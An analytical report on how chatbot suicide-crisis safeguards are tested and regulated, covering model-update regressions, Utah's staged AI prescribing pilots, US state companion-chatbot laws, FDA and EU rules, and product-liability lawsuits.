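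Updates to language models can change their behaviour a great deal. The Ash researchers sent ten prompts about suicide and self-harm to three successive OpenAI models, 100 times each, and had a language model judge whether the replies were potentially harmful.

| Model | Potentially harmful replies |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29% |

The researchers used the models without ChatGPT's extra safeguards, and ten prompts are a narrow basis for comparing models in general. But a developer whose app had passed testing on GPT-5, and who then switched to GPT-5.1 without retesting, would have had almost four times as many harmful replies to these prompts.

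Developers can't realistically repeat a test on 300,000 conversations after every update, but they can keep some of the old results valid by separating the trigger and the crisis message from the chatbot. The results for both then still hold when the chatbot is replaced, provided users write to the new one in much the same way.

When the trigger changes, engineers can run the old and new versions on the same stored conversations. Suppose the versions disagree on 400 out of 300,000. Clinicians can read only those 400 to learn whether the update catches more crises or fewer, because the two versions made the same decisions on the rest. The result is reliable only if the developers don't use the stored conversations to tune the trigger.

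Stored conversations are much less useful for testing the chatbot's own replies. If the new version answers the third message differently, the user's recorded fourth message no longer fits. Developers then have to test with simulated users before release and audit real conversations afterwards. They should also release the update to a small group first.

A trigger can become less reliable after it is tested, even if nobody changes the software, because its users change. Young people invent new slang for suicide, sometimes to get around filters, and a service may attract a different group of users.

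### Utah's prescribing pilot

A pilot in Utah has made the amount of evidence part of its rollout. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 5 October) that the state had approved Nolla Health's AI to write initial prescriptions for acne. Adults in Utah fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone, and the software produces a treatment plan within about 15 minutes.

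ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes how oversight loosens in three stages. For the first 100 patients, two doctors independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it. In the next stage, with up to 500 patients, the software issues prescriptions and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the last stage, a doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a human. To move up a stage, the company needs 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

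Utah had already allowed another company, Doctronic, to renew prescriptions with AI. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that doctors check renewals for the first 250 patients in real time and for the next 1,000 afterwards. If they found no failures at either stage, we could use the rule of three to estimate how high the failure rate could still be.

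| Pilot and stage | Patients | Upper bound after zero serious errors |
|---|---|---|
| Nolla, approval in advance | 100 | 3% |
| Nolla, review afterwards | 500 | 0.6% |
| Doctronic, check in real time | 250 | 1.2% |
| Doctronic, review afterwards | 1,000 | 0.3% |

With a bound of 0.6%, a service that went on to treat 100,000 people could still make 600 serious errors. The Doctronic figures look better, but that software covers 192 drugs, so the first 250 patients average little more than one per drug, and even a perfect record would show almost nothing about how reliably it handles any particular drug.

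Nolla's conditions for moving to the next stage have weaknesses too. During the first stage, two doctors can stop a bad prescription before it does harm, so the absence of serious adverse events reflects both the software and the doctors. How often the doctors agree with the software is more informative, but if they agree in 95 of 100 cases, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 10%.

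Rare errors also become harder to find in the last stage. Suppose that each month the software writes 1,000 prescriptions and one of them is wrong. A 10% sample has a one-in-ten chance of including it, so catching such an error would take ten months on average, unless a patient reported a side effect first.

These figures would be alarming for a suicide trigger, but they are easier to accept for acne because the software can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the pilot covers mild to moderate acne and that a human clinician handles prescriptions for any drug that isn't topical. So the software can't prescribe isotretinoin, an acne pill that can cause severe birth defects. A wrong choice from the list will usually cause irritation or fail to clear the skin. Patients also have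 weekly check-ins and can message a doctor at any time, so most errors should be found while they are still easy to correct.

The expected harm per patient is the error rate multiplied by the harm from each error. If a wrong cream counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed suicidal crisis as 1,000, an error rate of 0.6% in the acne service causes 0.006 units of harm per patient, while a miss rate of 0.1% causes 1 unit per person in crisis. Nolla's designers limited in advance how much harm an error could do, as the designers of insulin pumps did.

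The short drug list limits the harm a prescription can do, but it doesn't protect against a missed diagnosis. If the software mistakes a more serious skin disease for acne, the cream may be harmless while the patient loses weeks of proper treatment, an error that resembles missing a crisis.

Nolla's chief medical advisor, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch. Those tests can provide evidence of a low error rate only to the extent that the cases resemble the photos and answers that real patients send. Fadul also hopes to offer the service to patients as young as 13 and sees promise in treating urinary infections and influenza. Each new use could produce different errors, so results from adult acne patients would provide little evidence of its reliability.

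The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for 12 months and states that it is not an endorsement of the technology. The company, Nolla, can use the technology only for the services in its approved proposal, and all parties must sign any change to it. Nolla also can't use its terms of service to avoid liability for physical harm, so it has a financial reason to look for errors that a small sample would miss.

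A chatbot company could copy the staged rollout, but it would have to count people in crisis instead of all users. If 1% of users were in crisis, 500 users would include only about five such people. Even if the chatbot handled all five correctly, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate would be about 45%.

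## What regulators and legislators require

US states increasingly require chatbot companies to have and publish a crisis procedure, but the laws of California, New York, Oregon and Connecticut set no limit on how many crises the software may miss. Medical-device regulators can ask for evidence about missed crises, but only for products with a medical purpose. Courts examine a safeguard after someone is harmed, and they can find it inadequate even if the company complied with every statute.

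### Which chatbots the state laws cover

Nearly a dozen US states now require "companion chatbots" to detect suicidal expression and refer the user to crisis services, according to Hanson's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, an article for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. States define "companion" differently. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers any system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, points out that this may include tutors and general assistants not sold as companions.

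The Oregon Legislature's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) is narrower, applying only to systems designed to simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics and keeping up a personal dialogue. It also exempts software that solely supports patient care in a facility. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) exempts narrow, task-specific tools unless their main function is to discuss mental health. It also exempts a company that only supplies the underlying model and doesn't solely determine how others use it, so the duty usually falls on the business that runs the app.

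### What sets off the duty to respond

New York's law has been in force since November 2025 and California's since January 2026. The Oregon and Connecticut rules take effect in January 2027.

| | What the user must express | Standard for detection | What the company must publish or report | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm | Evidence-based methods for "measuring" suicidal ideation | Its protocol, and the yearly number of referrals from July 2027 | Injured people can sue for $1,000 per violation, or their actual damages if higher |
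| New York | Suicidal ideation or self-harm | "Reasonable efforts" | Nothing about its protocol or referrals | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day |
| Oregon | Ideation or intent, for suicide or self-harm | Evidence-based methods | Its protocol and the yearly number of referrals | Injured people can sue for the same amounts as in California |
| Connecticut | Anything "clearly indicating a risk" of suicide, self-harm or imminent violence | Evidence-based methods | Its protocol | Attorney general only |

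The New York wording comes from the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), and the penalty comes from Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*.

Small differences in wording between state laws could decide whether missing a hint is illegal. If a user mentions giving away treasured belongings but says nothing about death, a lawyer in Oregon could argue that this expresses intent, while the company could answer in Connecticut that it doesn't "clearly" indicate a risk. Sewell Setzer's question about coming home would be even harder to fit into the Connecticut definition, unless a court read it together with his earlier messages.

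The California Legislature put its "evidence-based" requirement in the section on annual reports, where it applies to "measuring" suicidal ideation. The separate section that requires a crisis referral doesn't mention evidence. A company might argue that the standard covers only its statistics, but a court could easily reject that reading, since the software has to identify suicidal ideation before anyone can count it.

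### A procedure or a result

As written, all four laws mainly require companies to have a procedure. California forbids a company to run a companion chatbot unless it "maintains a protocol", and New York requires a protocol to take reasonable efforts. A single missed crisis doesn't show that the company had no protocol. But if the software misses half of all explicit statements of crisis, a plaintiff could plausibly argue that the company never implemented its protocol. Washington's law addresses this directly by requiring companies to both maintain and implement the protocol, according to Gluck.

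Connecticut's law most clearly separates detecting a risk from acting on it. The detection method must be evidence-based, and the software must refer the user to help if it detects a risk. A company that used a sound method but missed someone has a much stronger defence than one whose software detected the danger and then displayed nothing.

Ordinary code can almost eliminate the second failure. Oregon requires a referral to 988 with contact information and a hyperlink, and the omissions in DistressBench show that companies can't rely on a language model to include all three every time. A circuit-breaker rule that adds an approved message is the obvious way to comply, and an engineer can test it completely.

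Two of the laws also address what happens after the first referral. If the user continues to express suicidal thoughts, Oregon requires "additional intervention" based on clinical best practices. Gluck observes that the law doesn't define this. Connecticut requires another referral, to mental health services. Companies may have trouble with both provisions, because some newer chatbots stop urging outside help almost as soon as the user declines it. Repeating the hotline message may not be enough in Oregon, but nobody has established which alternative works better.

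### What the published numbers can show

The annual reports in California and Oregon will count referrals. They will not count missed crises, false alarms or people who reached a counsellor.

The two hypothetical triggers each caught 9,200 crises in a million conversations, but a service using the one with 85% specificity would report 157,700 referrals, and a service using the one with 99.4% would report 15,140. The difference is entirely false alarms, though a reader might think that the first service was protecting ten times as many people, or that its users were in far more danger.

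The laws require companies to report only how many referrals they issued, which software can count exactly. Hanson therefore overstates the difficulty when he argues that companies will struggle to report accurately because language models miss passive suicidal thoughts. However, even an accurate count does not measure safety. A sample of conversations that clinicians had checked would be much more useful.

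An earlier version of California's bill called for regular audits by independent third parties, according to a California Legislature analysis. The law as passed does not require audits.

### The dispute over "evidence-based methods"

Hanson's main objections to the state laws are that none sets a threshold at which a chatbot must end the conversation, that no detection method has been validated at scale, and that the duty to detect conflicts with privacy law.

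It is probably better that legislators set no threshold for ending a conversation. Nobody has tested whether ending the chat is safer, so any cutoff would have been a guess. Specifying how companies should measure missed crises would have been more useful.

The objection about validation is stronger. Hanson knows of no method outside strict clinical settings that is scalable and highly accurate at predicting whether someone will self-harm or attempt suicide. One research approach, ecological momentary assessment, sends people short surveys throughout the day, but it depends on them continuing to answer honestly. The article also describes a test in which a user wrote that they had been wondering about death lately, "but not how or when it would happen". The chatbot treated this as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources.

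The laws require companies to notice what a user has expressed, which is considerably easier than predicting who will die. Given the published tests, a company could reasonably call a good classifier evidence-based for detecting explicit statements, but not indirect hints. Oregon's law makes that gap in the evidence harder to avoid because it refers to "intent".

The Connecticut General Assembly adopted two standards: evidence-based methods for detection and clinical best practices for the later referral. A company there therefore can't satisfy the detection rule just by hiring a clinical adviser. Hanson incorrectly presents Connecticut as having chosen "clinical best practices and expertise" as an alternative to evidence-based methods.

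The legislators' case starts from how little protection users had. The California Legislature analysis found "few meaningful safeguards" on companion platforms. The American Academy of Pediatrics in California and the advocacy group Common Sense Media supported the bill, while an industry coalition led by TechNet opposed it. If legislators had waited for a validated way to detect every kind of suicidal intent, companies could have continued to ignore users who stated it outright. An unnecessary crisis message also does little harm, so a fairly crude trigger is acceptable. That argument would not support an automatic call to the police, and none of the four laws requires one.

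Their flexible wording also lets companies adopt better evidence as it appears, whereas a fixed list of words or an approved model would soon be out of date. But companies won't know whether a court or an attorney general agrees with their choice until a dispute arises.

### The conflict with privacy law

A company has to infer something about a person's health to detect suicide risk. Hanson notes that laws such as Washington's My Health My Data Act restrict the use of health information even when software inferred it from other data. A trigger that reads a message, displays a hotline and keeps no record creates a fairly small conflict with these laws. The conflict grows if the company stores notes about earlier warning signs, as OpenAI does in its safety summaries, because those notes record the user's mental state.

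Testing adds to the privacy risk because people have to read thousands of real crisis conversations. Under one method in HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, an organisation can share records after removing 18 kinds of identifier. Removing them can also remove context that a classifier needs. If the company keeps that context, an unusual story or turn of phrase may identify the person who wrote it.

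Hanson adds that people may withdraw consent to the use of their data, as a Vermont law allows. Those who withdraw may be the ones with the most to hide, and their absence from the data would make a trigger look more accurate than it is.

When Facebook introduced automated detection of suicidal posts in 2017, it left out the European Union because of data protection rules. Legislators could reduce the conflict between privacy and safety duties by stating which data a company may keep for safety testing, for how long, and who may read it. Hanson suggests human review and clearer legal protection for companies that try to meet both duties.

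### When a wellness chatbot is not a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a product as a medical device if it is intended to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. Congress excluded software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle. Slides from the FDA (2025) give two examples. An app that sends daily motivational tips to reduce stress is not a device. An app that offers a "Skill of the Day" to patients diagnosed with anxiety may be one, but the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements for it. Riskier products need review before sale.

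The boundary therefore depends heavily on what the maker claims, even though the danger depends on who uses the product. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records that Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes the chatbot Ash, urged the committee to affirm that wellness chatbots like Ash can remain low-risk products under current rules. Diana Zuckerman, who heads the research centre NCHR, replied in effect that the categories overlap, because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis.

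Zuckerman's point is hard to dismiss. Ash needs two layers of crisis protection because some of its users are in danger, and a disclaimer doesn't change that. Still, Slingshot AI published a more informative audit than the state laws require, so a product's legal category is a poor guide to how carefully its maker has tested it.

### What the FDA's advisers asked for

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met on 6 November 2025 to consider a hypothetical chatbot that a doctor would prescribe to adults with major depression. By then the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices with AI, but none that used generative AI for mental health.

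The advisers wanted companies to report the rate of false negatives for safety events, which would include missed crises. They also favoured starting under a clinician's supervision and loosening that supervision in steps, much as Utah is doing with acne prescriptions. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) also suggests that patients agree a plan with their clinician before they start, in case their symptoms get worse, and that the app could include a one-tap button for reaching further help.

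The committee was much more worried about an over-the-counter version that would diagnose depression on its own. Such a product would have to detect suicidality, which the FDA summary lists among the tasks that current AI "cannot reliably perform". The advisers wanted any such product to fail closed, meaning that it would stop or escalate to a human when it was uncertain.

The FDA's advisers doubted that AI could be trusted to detect suicidality without a clinician. They gave no figure for an acceptable miss rate, and their advice doesn't bind the agency. Their caution still seems justified, because a product that diagnoses strangers also has to identify people who are guarded about suicidal thoughts. The legal position is awkward because several states require companion chatbots to detect suicidal expression.

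### What has happened since

The FDA has not yet turned the advice into requirements. On 18 August 2026 it announced a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which the FDA (2026) says is neither draft nor final guidance. In *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, Reuter (2026) reports that patients, doctors and companies sent in hundreds of comments.

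The FDA's discussion paper proposes rating each function by what the software does, from giving information to acting by itself, and by the consequences of an incorrect output. A chatbot that displays general advice about sleep would rank low on both scales, while software that decides by itself whether to summon a crisis team would rank near the top. According to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA has not explained what evidence each level would need or which functions count as devices. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years.

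The agency also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. This would be risky for a suicide trigger unless the monitoring looked for missed crises, because users who received no response rarely complain. According to the paper, the manufacturer must evaluate the finished device, even if another company built the underlying model.

In September 2026 MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. But some AI therapy may reach patients before the FDA has authorised it. Under a pilot called TEMPO, the FDA can agree not to enforce certain requirements while companies collect evidence from real use, so joining the pilot doesn't prove that a product's crisis response works. MedTech Dive lists the mental health companies Limbic and SonderMind among the pilot's four participants. Fierce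 Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot* describes Limbic's service as 20-minute phone therapy sessions for people on Medicare, with a voice AI agent overseen by clinicians.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

European device law comes closest to requiring deterministic software. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires medical device software to ensure "repeatability, reliability and performance in line with their intended use". It also requires the maker to reduce the risk from a single fault as far as possible. Neither provision sets a maximum miss rate, and a maker can't satisfy them with repeatable output alone.

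The regulation places software that informs diagnosis or treatment in a higher risk class if a wrong decision could cause death or serious harm. An automated suicide-risk trigger sold to clinicians could fall into the strictest class. A general chatbot with a hotline banner usually isn't covered because its maker doesn't claim a medical purpose, and much the same reasoning applies in the US.

The EU's AI Act adds a second route to regulation. Its list of high-risk systems includes software that triages emergency patients or sets priorities for emergency services. A chatbot that only shows a phone number is probably not covered, but software that ranks users for a crisis team might be. Makers of high-risk systems must provide for human oversight and state each system's accuracy in its instructions, which would give a hospital more information than a count of referrals.

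The UK also uses the intended purpose and function of mental health software to decide whether it is a medical device. The Online Safety Act requires the services it covers to deal with illegal content, including encouragement of suicide. The Act can restrict what a chatbot tells a user, but it doesn't require the chatbot to detect a crisis and hand the user over to a human.

### Whether a weak safeguard is a product defect

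Complying with a chatbot law doesn't protect a company from other lawsuits. The California and Oregon legislatures both made the new duties additional to existing ones. Bereaved families have mostly relied on older law, especially product liability, under which a company can be responsible for a defective product even if nobody proves the company was careless.

The best-known ruling came in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. A missing crisis response can count as a defect in the app because it is a design choice, not an opinion the chatbot expressed. But the ruling only let Garcia pursue the claim, and no jury decided whether the app was defective because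 Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026. Other courts don't have to follow Conway's ruling.

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in a California state court, alleging defective design, failure to warn and negligence. Under one test in California law, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, considering whether a safer alternative was feasible. A company whose chatbot never shows a crisis line after a user explicitly states suicidal intent would struggle to defend itself, since showing one is cheap and competitors already do it. Failing to respond to intent expressed in a private code would be easier to defend, because no known trigger would reliably have caught it.

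In a lawsuit, a company's own records could matter more than how often its software misses danger. If a court accepts the Raines' claim about the messages OpenAI's monitoring flagged, the dispute will be about how the company responded rather than whether software could detect the danger. Good detection with a weak response can therefore create more legal risk for a company than the system's designers expect. A California law in force since January 2026 also bars defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

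The families still have to prove that the defect contributed to the death. OpenAI can point to the many times ChatGPT urged Adam Raine to seek help. There is too little research on how often automated responses change the outcome to settle the question.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts can presume a product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm, or if the company refused to disclose relevant evidence. A developer will find a liability claim much harder to answer if it can't reconstruct which version of its trigger was running, what the trigger detected and what the user saw.
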